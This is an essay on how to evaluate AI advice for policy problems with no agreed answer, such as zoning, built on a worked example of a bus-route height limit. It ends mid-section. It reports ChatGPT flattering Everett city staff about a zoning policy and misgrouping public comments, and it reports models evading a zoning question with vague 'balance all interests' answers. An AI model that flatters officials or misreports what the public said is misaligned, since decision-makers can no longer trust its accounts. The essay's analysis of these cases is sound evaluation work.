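# Evaluating AI decision support on problems with no agreed answer

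## Wicked problems and the advice AI gives on them

Councils, ministries and individual officials now ask AI systems for advice on questions such as where to allow new housing or how to reduce homelessness. These systems are usually large language models, programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it, and they recommend or analyse options for whoever makes the decision. The people affected by the decision disagree about what a good outcome would be, and there is no list of correct answers to check the advice against. Planning theorists call such questions wicked problems. Evaluators therefore need other ways to tell good advice from bad.

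### Tame and wicked problems

The standard description of wicked problems comes from Rittel and Webber, professors of design and city planning respectively at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they argued that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail because science had developed to deal with "tame" problems, while policy problems are "wicked". By "wicked" they meant malignant or tricky, without implying bad intent.

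Their examples of tame problems include a chess player trying to force mate in five moves, a mathematician solving an equation and a chemist working out the structure of an unknown compound. Each knows the goal and can tell when they have reached it. A tame problem may still be very hard. On this account, nearly every public policy question is wicked, including where to run a freeway, how to set a tax rate, what schools should teach and what to do about street crime.

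Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. Several overlap, so the ten are easier to follow in four groups: how people define the problem, how they judge solutions, how they test solutions, and who is responsible for the result.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. To describe poverty, a planner has to say what causes it, and one who blames the regional economy will collect different facts and favour different remedies from one who blames poor schooling. A wicked problem also has many possible explanations, and the choice among them determines the kind of remedy. Street crime may come from too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and each explanation leads to a different programme. Every wicked problem is also a symptom of another problem. Street crime may be a symptom of poverty, for example, and poverty a symptom of something else. Finally, every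 wicked problem is essentially unique. Two cities that want a subway may look alike, but a local difference can outweigh everything they share.

A wicked problem has no stopping rule. A chess player can stop at mate, but a planner stops because the money, time or patience has run out. Solutions to wicked problems are good or bad rather than true or false, and people with different interests will grade the same plan differently. Rittel and Webber argue that it makes no sense to talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems until someone has imposed severe qualifications. There is also no limit to the possible solutions. The rules of chess cover every move, but no rulebook sets out the permissible ways to tackle street crime. Rittel and Webber raised the ideas of disarming the police and repealing some of the laws that define crimes, but a planner can never show that the list of options is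 complete.

Solutions to wicked problems are also hard to test. A freeway indefinitely affects traffic, house prices and the neighbourhoods it cuts through, and the later effects may outweigh the early ones, so there is no immediate or ultimate test of the solution. A city also cannot build the freeway to see how it works and then undo it, because the money has been spent and people have moved. Rittel and Webber called each attempt a one-shot operation, with little chance to learn by trial and error.

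The remaining property is that planners have "no right to be wrong", because other people live with the consequences of their decisions. Scientists, by contrast, are not blamed by their colleagues for proposing a hypothesis that turns out false, because refutation is part of how science advances.

Critics have since argued that real problems fall on a scale from tame to wicked. Rittel proposed that planners treat their work as an argument among the people concerned. The ten properties of wicked problems are still the usual starting point.

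### Unknown facts and conflicting aims

People may disagree about a policy because they expect different results or because they want different results. Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems do not separate these two kinds of disagreement. A freeway has no immediate test because facts about its effects are missing. Rittel and Webber also make claims about aims when they say that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity.

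One way to separate factual disagreements from other disagreements is to imagine that the city has a perfect forecast of the freeway's effects for fifty years, including every journey time, demolished house and shop closure. Any disagreement that the forecast would settle is about facts. A commuter who gains ten minutes and a family that loses its house would probably still disagree, because their dispute is about more than facts.

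Missing facts can do great damage even when people agree on the goal. Almost everyone in Britain wants people who leave prison to commit fewer crimes. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service that the Ministry of Justice began in 2014 to reach that goal. The ministry ran no pilot and paid 21 private companies by results, but data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended then fell slightly, while the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Gilbert considers the reform a failure because the rise outweighed the fall. Someone who cared most about how many people stop offending might have judged it a little less harshly, so choosing how to measure success still involved a choice about aims.

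Better forecasts can settle a dispute about facts, but settling a dispute about aims takes a vote, a bargain, a public discussion, or an official with the authority to choose. A recommendation on whether to build depends on both facts and aims, so an evaluator has to examine both to judge the advice.

### Ground truth and the ordinary benchmark

Ground truth is a correct answer known independently of the system being tested. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a ground-truth answer. The evaluator runs the system on every task and reports the share of outputs that match those answers.

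For systems that sort things into classes, evaluators usually report two further numbers, precision and recall. Suppose a police camera system checks 1,000 number plates and flags 60. To calculate both numbers, evaluators need the register of stolen vehicles, which lists 50 of the 1,000 plates, including 45 of the 60 flagged. Precision is the share of flagged plates that belong to stolen cars, which is 45/60, or 75%. Recall is the share of stolen cars' plates that the system flagged, which is 45/50, or 90%.

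Much of what language models produce cannot be checked against a record. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a study of language models in policing, gives the example of an AI-written summary of a meeting. The participants may later dispute whether somebody raised a point, or what the meeting concluded, and if no one made a recording they have only their memories to go on. There was still a fact about what happened, and a recording would have preserved it. Choosing the route for a freeway is different because no recording could supply the right answer.

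Evaluators without ground truth have to compare the output with a substitute, called a reference standard, such as a panel's ratings or an official's past decisions. *Street-Level AI* (2025) studied how well off-the-shelf language models rank people for scarce homelessness services, using two reference standards: the scores of an established official system and the help that caseworkers had actually allocated. The researchers had the models choose between pairs of people, and also combined such choices into a single ranking of everyone. Agreement with the official scores was negligible and in places negative, and the models predicted the real allocations poorly.

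The researchers took the poor predictions as a sign that the models lacked caseworkers' unwritten expertise. That interpretation is sound only to the extent that the caseworkers were right, and a critic of the existing service could count the same mismatch in the models' favour. The study also found that the models' judgements were inconsistent without explicit information about each person's risks. This finding is harder to explain away, because an evaluator can detect inconsistency without trusting either the official scores or the caseworkers.

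AI systems have improved fast on tasks where ground truth exists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They were writing about the automation of AI research, which most evaluators measure with verifiable tasks. In their own first open-ended evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

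Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the evaluations with newer models, so the size of the gap may change. Their evidence also comes from research, not public policy. Reviewers could reach a clear verdict without an answer key because they broadly agree on what makes a good research paper, but people who live along the route of a freeway have no such agreement on what makes a good route. A model's high marks in mathematics or programming are therefore weak grounds for trusting its advice on zoning, although the gap does not show that the advice is bad.

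### AI advice already in use

AI decision support includes finding evidence, summarising what the public has said, drafting rules, and recommending an option, but a person or an elected body still makes the decision. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) observed in *KITA AI* that most such systems tend to deliver a single consensus outcome even where stakeholders (the people and groups affected by a decision or entitled to a say in it) are in conflict. Their design instead uses several language model agents to generate arguments from different stakeholders' positions, and it gives decision-makers the reasons behind each position.

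Some government uses of AI deal with relatively tame problems. In June 2026 the British government announced, in *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, that the councils of Barnet, Camden and Dorset were testing a system that gives planning officers an initial assessment of householder applications, such as loft conversions. The officer checks the application against existing local rules and makes the decision. This work still takes plenty of judgement, but it differs from advising on what the rules should be, because the rules are already settled.

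Policy Atlas comes closer to that. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, built it to help officials find out what has worked elsewhere. An official describes a policy problem, and the tool searches OpenAlex, a database of more than 400 million academic works, and Overton, which holds more than 20 million policy documents. It screens the results for relevance, extracts the findings, scores the strength of the evidence and returns a report with citations. According to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*, roughly 100 people across UK government departments had piloted the tool by September 2026, including staff of the energy, health and culture departments, and it had supported more than 1,000 searches. Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* explains that the tool scores evidence because officials need to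 know what kind of evidence lies behind a claim and how much weight to put on it, which a fluent summary can leave out.

*What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports on pilots in which 50 officials, 40 from the health department and the rest from the Cabinet Office, used an AI tool on live policy questions. The officials valued being able to see quickly what other countries had tried. One research officer said that the tool had saved a great deal of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. These are users' impressions, gathered through interviews, chat channels and usage data, and they concern convenience more than whether anyone reached a better policy. Nesta plans to add a comparison of policy options next, and regards the lack of shared standards for evaluating such tools as a problem for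 the whole field.

Other officials simply use a chatbot. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, drew on thousands of pages of chat logs that two public broadcasters had obtained from cities in Washington state. Staff had asked about housing supply, tenant protections and long-term development plans. One employee in Everett asked for an analysis of a proposed zoning policy for a low-income neighbourhood, and ChatGPT described the policy as "thoughtfully designed to balance the need for affordable housing" with a modest local economy. It gave similar praise to other city documents. Sanford attributed this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. The praise is consistent with sycophancy, but the zoning policy may have merited it, and the reply alone is not enough to tell.

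In a second exchange in Everett, staff asked ChatGPT to identify the main themes in public comments on the city's draft plan. It placed 29 comments in a "high growth" group and reported serious concern about the pace of development. An employee reread all 29 and found that they mostly favoured more housing and higher density. The employee could catch this error by checking the comments, but nobody had anything comparable for checking the praise for the zoning policy.

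Asking an AI to draft a regulation can also mean asking it to make policy choices. In December 2025 Lee Spell, the manager of Kingsland, a city of some 20,000 people in Georgia, gave ChatGPT the data centre regulations that another county had proposed and asked it to write a version for his own city. The council passed the result 3–0 less than three months later. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), which draws on 1,974 of Spell's chat sessions, the chatbot wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise. A data centre's owner and its neighbours want different things from a noise standard. Spell's case is unusually well documented, but AI use in the public sector is common. Transformer cites Gallup figures showing that more than 40% of US public-sector employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter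 of 2024.

National governments have begun to formalise their use of AI advice. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved its own AI adviser. Al Amir reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that 32 specialised AI assistants are to analyse policies and laws, assess their likely impact and make recommendations to ministers. The prime minister said that he wanted "faster and more accurate decisions". The cabinet can measure how quickly it makes decisions, but it can measure their accuracy only if there is a correct decision to compare them with.

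### The corridor case

The corridor case is an invented example, small enough to work through by hand. A town council must decide how tall buildings can be along a bus route, where the current limit is two storeys. The council has three options and asks an AI adviser which to choose.

| Option | Height limit | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Six storeys | A quota of affordable homes and a new park |
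| B | Four storeys | Nothing further |
| C | Two storeys | The present rule stays |

Three groups have an interest in the outcome. Tenants worry most about rent and whether they can stay in the area. Shopkeepers would welcome more customers but fear years of building work outside their doors. Homeowners care about light, quiet and the value of their houses, and many would like a park.

Nobody knows some of the facts the council needs, such as whether developers will build once the limit rises, whether rents will fall or only rise more slowly, and whether some shops will close because of the construction. The council cannot run a trial either, because a six-storey block will stand for decades. The question it put to the adviser is also open to challenge. A tenant might say that the real problem is rent and that changing building heights is only one way to address it, while a shopkeeper might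 be more concerned about the empty premises along the road.

Suppose the adviser recommends option A. It forecasts how many homes developers will build and how rents will change, and it concludes that the gain to tenants outweighs the homeowners' loss of light. In ten years the council could compare the forecasts with what happened, although it would never see what would have happened under B or C. That comparison would not settle whether the tenants' gain matters more than the homeowners' loss. A tenant and a homeowner could accept every figure in the reply and still disagree about whether the advice was good.

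## Why an answer key fails, and what can still be checked

To turn the corridor case into a benchmark item, an evaluator would describe the bus route, offer options A, B and C, and record one as correct. Scoring replies this way requires four assumptions, and wicked problems undermine all of them.

| Assumption | Why scoring needs it | Property of wicked problems that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The question is fixed | Every system has to answer the same question | There is no definitive formulation |
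| The set of answers is closed | The marker has to recognise every acceptable answer | Nobody can list all the possible solutions |
| One answer is correct | The marker needs something to compare replies with | Solutions are good or bad, not true or false |
| The test can be repeated | Results from past cases have to carry over to the next one | Each attempt is a one-shot operation on an essentially unique problem |

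A planner who knew the town might reply that building heights matter less than the empty premises along the road. That could be the most useful advice the council gets, but an evaluator with a three-option key would have to mark it wrong. A proposal for six storeys near the bus stops and three elsewhere would also be marked wrong. Evaluators can accept free text instead, but then somebody has to judge whether an unexpected answer is acceptable, because the key doesn't cover it.

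The assumption of a single correct answer causes more trouble, because the resulting scores look normal. Imagine 100 rezoning items, each a choice between allowing more building and keeping the present rule. One author marks building as correct in 70 of them, while another, who cares more about light and quiet, marks it as correct in 30. A system that always recommends building scores 70% against the first key and 30% against the second. Each score measures how often the system agreed with the person who wrote the key.

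Repetition matters because evaluators often learn which answer is right from what happened in many similar cases. They also trust an average because they expect the next case to resemble the earlier ones. But the council can build along its bus route only once, and a system that did well on 500 past rezonings may still give bad advice about a street where one landowner is about to sell half the plots.

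*AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) makes the related argument that machine learning methods in general work best when conditions stay the same, examples are independent of one another and designers can draw a boundary around the problem. Turning a wind farm's turbines to get the most power fits that description well, but monitoring wildlife for conservation does not, because the monitoring changes how people use the land and how the authorities enforce the rules. The system has therefore altered the place it was meant to measure by the time an evaluator collects the results.

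High benchmark scores can still impress officials, and Turobov (2025), in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, worries that they create a false sense of readiness for political work. The paper describes a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Britain's compensation scheme for people infected by contaminated blood. The model received the proposed scheme and criticism of it, with instructions to judge the scheme as a member of a high-level political committee would. It recommended sending the regulations back for revision, with timelines, a budget allocation and an impact assessment. Turobov thought this recommendation was outside the range of sensible political decisions. The evidence is a single reply from a model that newer ones have since overtaken, and the verdict is Turobov's own. A victim who had waited decades for payment might have judged the reply differently, hating the delay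 or welcoming the firm timetable.

### Degrees of wickedness

Some policy scholars think "wicked" is too sweeping a word to support conclusions like these. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, argue that nobody really solves the hardest policy problems, and that a more realistic standard is progress towards improving or managing them. According to a summary of their objections by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, also titled *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), treating a problem as a single intractable whole gives a planner nowhere to start. It also encourages governments to attempt sweeping change when small interventions might help, and to count anything short of transformation as failure.

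An evaluator can use Alford and Head's standard to ask whether the advice would leave the town better off than the present rule would. People may still disagree about what "better off" means, but they no longer have to compare the advice with a perfect solution that nobody can describe.

Problems with all the attributes on Rittel and Webber's list may also be rare. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* reports a survey of policy experts, who saw few, if any, policy problems as having them all. Food policy is often cited as a wicked problem, yet most people agree that the aim is to grow enough safe and nutritious food, and they would recognise success. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot settle which problems are wicked, especially since there are no agreed rules for deciding whether a problem has a given attribute.

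Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, go further and reject the concept. They replace it with "problematicity", the distance between the people inquiring into a problem. That distance is mainly political and consists of differences in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. On their account, a problem stays highly problematic only while people explicitly keep those distances wide, so that they cannot reach even partial answers. Practitioners make progress by breaking the problem into smaller questions, closing some and reopening others. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* is harsher still and traces the concept to an outdated pessimism about the social sciences.

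These critics are right that a problem can be partly wicked, so an evaluator should test the four assumptions separately. A council that wants slower traffic outside a school can lower the speed limit for six months, measure how fast people drive and then restore the old limit. Parents and commuters may disagree about how much delay is acceptable, so there is still no single correct limit. But the council can repeat the test and check a forecast of the change in speed against the measurements.

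Since the 1990s, policy analysts have often classified problems by how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far the people concerned agree on values. A problem with firm knowledge and agreed values is tame. If people agree on values but knowledge is poor, the difficulty is finding out what works, and if knowledge is firm but values conflict, it is choosing what to aim for. Wicked problems lack both certainty and agreement. Officials are often tempted to treat a problem as more settled than it is. They may then leave out whatever matters most to the people who disagree with them, which makes the dispute harder to resolve.

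Pérez-Ortiz uses a version of this scheme to match problems to methods of evaluation. For tame problems, she suggests standard AI practice. Where knowledge is poor, she suggests testing whether a recommendation holds up across many possible futures. Where people dispute the values, she suggests mapping the wider system and using Pareto-style evaluation, which compares options without first deciding whose interests count most. In the corridor case, if the adviser's own figures showed that option A was better than option B for tenants, shopkeepers and homeowners alike, an evaluator could fault a recommendation of B without ranking the three groups. Usually, though, different options are better for different people, and then the method only rules out some of them. For fully wicked problems, she also wants people to be able to monitor the system and revise it once it is in use.

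A newer typology by Lazo, Kerstens and Greco changes the scales slightly. As ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) explains, they use the complexity of the system and the divergence between stakeholders, and illustrate the four combinations with the COVID-19 pandemic:

- Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown involved a manageable system and little disagreement.
- Allocating hospital resources to COVID-19 patients involved a complicated system but fairly settled goals.
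- Setting rules for remote work involved a simpler system and a lot of disagreement.
- Protecting the public's mental health combined a complicated system with deep disagreement.

Their stakeholder scale covers differences in knowledge and power as well as values, which makes sense for someone choosing how to run a negotiation. The older pair of scales is more convenient for checking advice because it separates disputes about facts from disputes about aims.

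### Sorting the claims in one piece of advice

The corridor case as a whole belongs in the wicked corner, since the council lacks facts and the three groups want different things. Individual sentences in the advice may still be quite tame. Suppose the adviser gives four reasons for recommending option A:

| Claim | Kind | How an evaluator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "All 60 plots on the route now have a two-storey limit." | Factual | Look up the planning register today |
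| "Under option A, developers will complete 300 homes within ten years." | Predictive | Count the homes in ten years, if the council chooses A |
| "Those homes will keep rents 5% lower than they would otherwise have been." | Causal | Estimate what rents would have been without them, using evidence from comparable places |
| "The tenants' gain outweighs the homeowners' loss of light." | Evaluative | No record or measurement can settle it |

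An evaluator can score only the factual claim straight away. The prediction can't be scored for ten years. The causal claim is harder still to score, because the council will never see what rents would have been under another option. An evaluator can check whether studies of other towns support the 5% figure and whether the adviser has reported them accurately. Those checks support a judgement about the strength of the evidence, which may change when someone publishes a better study.

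No score can show whether the evaluative claim is right. An evaluator can still check whether the adviser openly presents it as a value judgement, gives reasons for it and avoids contradicting it later. The recommendation to choose A depends on all four claims, so a weakness in any of them weakens the recommendation.

Counting correct claims can hide this dependence. Suppose a longer reply contains 20 claims: 12 factual, three predictive, three causal and two value judgements. An evaluator who checks the factual claims and finds 11 correct might report that the advice is 92% accurate. That figure covers only the factual claims and leaves out both value judgements, either of which could reverse the recommendation.

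Some sentences also belong to more than one kind. "Option A will provide 60 affordable homes" is a prediction, but whether it comes true depends on what counts as affordable. A developer may mean rent 20% below the market rate, while a tenant may mean rent equal to a third of a low wage. The evaluator has to define "affordable" before scoring the claim, and so takes a side in an argument that the town may not have settled.

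AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* has a good example of conflicting advice that a fact check can't settle. It compares two replies to a question about the best way to reduce traffic congestion in a city. One recommends charging drivers because this cuts peak-hour traffic by 15–25% and raises money for public transport. The other recommends expanding public transport because it serves people on all incomes and reduces emissions. AlgorithmWatch regards both as factually defensible, but they prioritize different values and lead to different policies. One reply calls charging "the most efficient solution" and the other says that public transport addresses "the root cause". Someone who checked only the percentages would miss that efficiency depends on which costs and benefits the adviser counts, and that naming a root cause means picking one explanation of congestion over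 others.

An adviser can make more of its reply checkable by stating the value judgement as a condition, as in "If the council puts lower rents before daylight, option A is the best choice." The council still decides whether lower rents matter more than daylight. An evaluator can then focus on whether option A would lower rents the most, which is a causal question with evidence to examine.

### A benchmark for urban planners

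Deng, Zhu and colleagues nonetheless built a scored benchmark for planning, Urban Planning Bench, which they introduced in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (June 2026) and used to compare 25 language models on 405 scenarios. They adapted material from American and Chinese professional examinations and from university courses so that they could test each model in both national settings. The scenarios cover four areas of knowledge (planning principles, neighbouring disciplines, governance, and practice) at five levels, from recalling facts to evaluating. The levels come from Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks that teachers use to design courses and exams.

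Each level has its own type of item, and the averages across all 25 models vary widely:

| Level | What a typical item asks for | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | The one correct statement in a list | 89.6% |
| Understand | All the correct statements in a list | 55.3% |
| Apply | An answer to a practical planning scenario | 76.2% |
| Analyze | Whether a statement is true or false | 81.8% |
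| Evaluate | The technical term that fits a description | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues regard the "Evaluate" level as the most direct test of practical wisdom. One item at this level describes a city that grows from a single centre into several loosely connected ones, and the correct answer is "Multiple nuclei model", the name of a theory by Harris and Ullman. A student could get the item right by memorising a glossary, while an experienced planner who had forgotten the name would get it wrong. The subject is a wicked one, and the item has a fixed question and one correct answer because its writers removed everything that people might argue about.

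The format of the items probably also explains part of the pattern in the scores. Deng and colleagues found that models did better at "Analyze" than at "Understand", even after allowing for how difficult experts thought the items were, and concluded that planning knowledge has an unusual structure. But anyone can get about half of a set of true-or-false questions right by guessing, and it is much harder to guess every correct statement in a list. On the American items, the weakest model scored 8.6% at "Understand" and 56.8% at "Analyze", where guessing would score about 50%.

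To mark the answers, the team combined an LLM judge (a language model that scores the outputs of other models) with a panel of five planning academics and practitioners. They tried nine versions of the judge's instructions on 60 scenarios and compared its scores with the experts'. They measured agreement with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the answers in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations for the nine versions ranged from 0.375 to 0.674, and the 0.67 that Deng and colleagues report is the highest.

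Picking the best of nine versions on a sample of 60 scenarios favours one that happened to suit those scenarios, so agreement on new ones would probably be lower. The choice of measure also matters. The version whose scores were closest to the experts' on average had a rank correlation of only 0.521, because a judge can give scores close to the experts' but rank the answers differently. A judge that gave every answer ten points too many could still have a perfect rank correlation.

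Deng and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap reflects a real difference between structured marking and professional judgement more than measurement error. That is possible, but 0.67 is consistent with either explanation. Comparing the five experts with one another would help. If they agreed closely with each other but not with the LLM judge, the judge would be the more likely source of the gap.

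The finding most relevant to the corridor case came from reading the models' replies. Deng and colleagues gave models a request for a zoning variance, an exception to local building rules, that set neighbourhood preservation against new affordable housing. The models typically listed the relevant considerations, such as community character, housing supply, property rights and precedent, and then concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests. Deng and colleagues call this "wickedness paralysis", and argue that a professional planner has to take a position and accept responsibility for it. They call the behaviour typical but don't say how often it occurred.

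Whether this is a failure depends on what the council wants from its adviser. Turobov faulted a model that did commit to a decision. An elected council might prefer an adviser that explains the conflict and leaves the choice to people voters can remove. But "balance all interests" is poor advice even by that standard, because any of the three heights along the bus route could be described as a balance. The models' answers could have matched each option to the priority it suits, so that the council knew what it was choosing between. An evaluator should therefore decide before scoring whether the adviser's job is to recommend an option or to explain the options.

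The study's choice of models is another weakness. Of the 25 it tested, 22 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most of these are small. The other three, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, were among their makers' cheaper models. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that leading systems would probably score higher, yet they place value judgements in a "zone of persistent incapacity" for AI. The behaviour of small and now outdated models is weak evidence that any incapacity will persist.

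The paper also includes a figure comparing its original averages for the four areas of knowledge with verified ones. The original averages ran from 48.2% to 72.4%. The verified ones run from 65.6% to 69.3%, so the four areas are almost level. The original average for planning practice was more than 17 points too low. The paper still says that models do poorly in governance and practice, the areas that supposedly need the most practical wisdom, although governance now has the second-highest average. It is good that the team published the correction, but their explanation fits the old averages better than the new ones.

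### Optimising a policy

Urban Planning Bench removes the disputes from its questions. Another approach keeps the competing interests and asks a model to search for the policy that best satisfies them. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed this in *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), which says suitable prompts can "approximately optimize" what an AI system writes about policy. The prompts borrow from operations research, the mathematical study of how to plan and run complicated activities.

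In RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), the decision scientist John Hollywood explains the procedure. The user describes the objectives, available resources, risks and a set of virtual stakeholders for the model to play. Playing each stakeholder, the model assesses a draft policy against that stakeholder's main concerns and suggests changes. It keeps the changes that improve the stakeholders' overall satisfaction, writes a new draft and repeats the assessment. Operations researchers call this kind of step-by-step search a metaheuristic. It looks for increasingly better versions but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

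Hollywood and his colleagues tried the method on a strategy for reducing violent crime. They found the draft substantially more detailed and closer to the evidence than one they got by simply asking for a strategy. Both are real advantages that other people could check, but they don't show that the people affected would accept its trade-offs, since the model played the stakeholders as well as writing the policy. Hollywood calls the work a very small pilot and says that such drafts are suited only to starting a discussion.

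Rittel and Webber had operations research in mind when they objected to talk of optimal solutions. They argued that an analyst can search for an optimum only after somebody has settled the set of possible solutions, the constraints and the measure of performance, and that settling these is the wicked part of the problem.

The measure of performance can determine which option wins, even if the ratings stay the same and the model makes no calculation errors. Suppose the virtual tenant, shopkeeper and homeowner rate the three options for the bus route out of ten. Option A gets 9, 5 and 3, option B gets 6 from each, and option C gets 2, 6 and 8. Adding up the ratings gives 17 for A, 18 for B and 16 for C, so B wins. If the council counts the tenant's rating twice because most residents rent, A wins with 26 against 24 for B and 18 for C. If it instead counts the homeowner's rating three times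 because homeowners have put their savings into the street, C wins with 32 against 30 for B and 23 for A.

RAND's method has an advantage over asking a chatbot what to do, because the user has to write down the objectives and the stakeholders. A tenant can read the list and object that it leaves out people who want to move to the town but cannot afford to. The council can also rerun the procedure with different weights. If option B won every time, the council would have less reason to argue about the weights. In this example each option wins under one of the three weightings, so the council has to choose the weights before the model can optimise anything.

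## Checking how the advice frames the problem

An adviser that attributes high rents to a shortage of homes is likely to recommend taller buildings. Because the description of a wicked problem suggests a remedy, an evaluator can judge the description first, without knowing how tall the buildings along the bus route should be.

### Planning as an argument

In Rittel's argumentative model of planning, a planner keeps raising questions and debates the pros and cons of each possible answer with the people concerned. Rittel held that everyone involved, including the planner, shares both the knowledge and the ignorance of a wicked problem, so a planner has no better claim than a tenant to say what the problem is.

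Kunz and Rittel's *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970) proposes a way to record such debates, called an issue-based information system (IBIS). It has three main elements. An issue is a question in dispute, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports or opposes a position. IBIS also records questions of fact so that somebody can look up the answers. An argument can start a new issue. If a planner argues that taller buildings will lower rents, a tenant can ask whether they really will, and that question then gets its own positions and arguments. IBIS keeps a history of the debate that everyone can inspect, but it doesn't calculate which position wins.

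An evaluator can use the same elements to take a piece of advice apart. Suppose the adviser sends the council this reply:

> Rents are high because the town has too few homes. The council should allow six storeys. Developers would complete 300 homes within ten years, which would keep rents 5% lower than otherwise. A four-storey limit would attract too few developers. Homeowners would lose some light, but the new park would make up for it.

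| Issue | Position | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why are rents high? | Too few homes | None | None |
| How tall should buildings be? | Six storeys | 300 homes, rents 5% lower | Homeowners lose light |
| | Four storeys | None | Too few developers would build |
| | Two storeys (not in the reply) | None | None |
| Does anything make up for the lost light? | The new park does | None | None |

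The adviser gives no argument for its diagnosis of high rents, although most of the case for six storeys depends on it. A tenant could offer a different diagnosis, such as that wages have fallen behind, and the council would then have to consider remedies unrelated to height. The reply also leaves out the two-storey limit, which many homeowners would defend. Nobody has argued that a park would compensate residents for having a dark kitchen.

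Other gaps don't show in the table, because an issue the reply never raises has no row. Shopkeepers fear years of building work, and there are empty premises along the road, but the reply mentions neither. An evaluator can find these omissions only by comparing the table with other people's lists, for instance by asking a tenant, a shopkeeper and a homeowner which issues they would raise.

The number of filled cells is a poor score. One evaluator might count the 300 homes and the lower rents as two arguments, while another counts them as two steps in one argument. An adviser could also fill every cell with something weak. The table is more useful as a list of questions to ask the adviser.

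### Writing the objectives

Advice can also go wrong in its objectives, the list of things the decision is meant to achieve. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared objectives written by AI with those that professional decision analysts had published for six organisational and policy decisions. These included how to evacuate large buildings and how a defence department should manage its energy. For each decision, they gave GPT-4o Mini a one-sentence request and a longer one that explained what a good set of objectives looks like.

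They rated the 12 resulting sets on nine properties from value-focused thinking, decision analyst Ralph Keeney's method of working out what you want before comparing options. A rating of 1 means strong disagreement that the set has the property, and 7 means strong agreement.

| Property | What it requires | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow the objectives | 6.25 |
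| Controllable | The choice of option affects each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | Analysts can get the information they need | 5 |
| Essential | The set contains only what is needed to find the best option | 3 |
| Nonredundant | No concern counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | The set covers everything that might reasonably affect the choice | 2.75 |
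| Decomposable | Analysts can assess each objective separately and then combine the results | 2.75 |
| Concise | Very similar objectives are grouped together | 2 |

The two researchers rated every set separately before agreeing on joint ratings, and their separate ratings had a rank correlation of 0.927. At least one author of each original paper then reviewed the results.

The model wrote good individual objectives but poor sets of objectives. Most sets had 20 objectives, and many were means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. For automated driving, the model proposed minimising response time, which matters because it affects safety. The longer request ruled out means objectives, but the model kept including them. The longer request raised only 15 of the 54 ratings and lowered six.

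Means objectives, which matter only because they serve another objective, can distort a comparison of options. Suppose a council scores each building height limit on both "maximise new homes" and "minimise rents". If new homes matter only because they lower rents, a limit that allows more homes gets credit twice for the same benefit, while homeowners' daylight counts once.

Simon and Siebert then tested two changes on two of the six cases, cybersecurity and drug development. They criticised the model's first set of objectives, without telling it how to fix the faults, and asked for a revision. They also added step-by-step guidance to the original request. Each change alone helped a little. Together they cut both sets to six objectives and raised the nonredundancy rating from 2 to 5 for cybersecurity and from 2.5 to 5 for drug development. The completeness rating changed much less, from 3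 to 4 for cybersecurity and from 5 to 4.5 for drug development.

The human critics mostly helped the model remove surplus objectives and did little to help it find missing ones, which matter more when checking whether advice has left people out. Simon and Siebert also rated the sets that their own criticism had shaped, which may have made their ratings generous.

They recommend that people write their own objectives before looking at the AI's, so that its list doesn't anchor them. People should then merge the two lists, ask the AI to sharpen each objective, remove the overlaps themselves and check the final set against the decision. Keeney thought two of the AI's lists were "better than most individuals could create", but not good enough for a careful analysis without revision.

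GPT-4o Mini is well out of date. Simon and Siebert found broadly the same weaknesses in a few larger models of the time, but current ones may do better. Their choice of cases is a more lasting limitation. They picked organisational decisions so that individual tastes wouldn't affect the objectives, and judged completeness largely against the experts' lists. But along the bus route, the differences between tenants, shopkeepers and homeowners are the main difficulty. If the expert left the shopkeepers' concerns off the list, an adviser that also left them out would look complete.

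### Offering the same few remedies

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied whether language models keep returning to a narrow set of solutions to climate change. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably (post-training). They asked models from eight open families for the best or most promising solution, using 64 wordings and repeating each one 50 times per model. They extracted the solutions with another language model, sorted them into 48 topics and calculated how often each came up.

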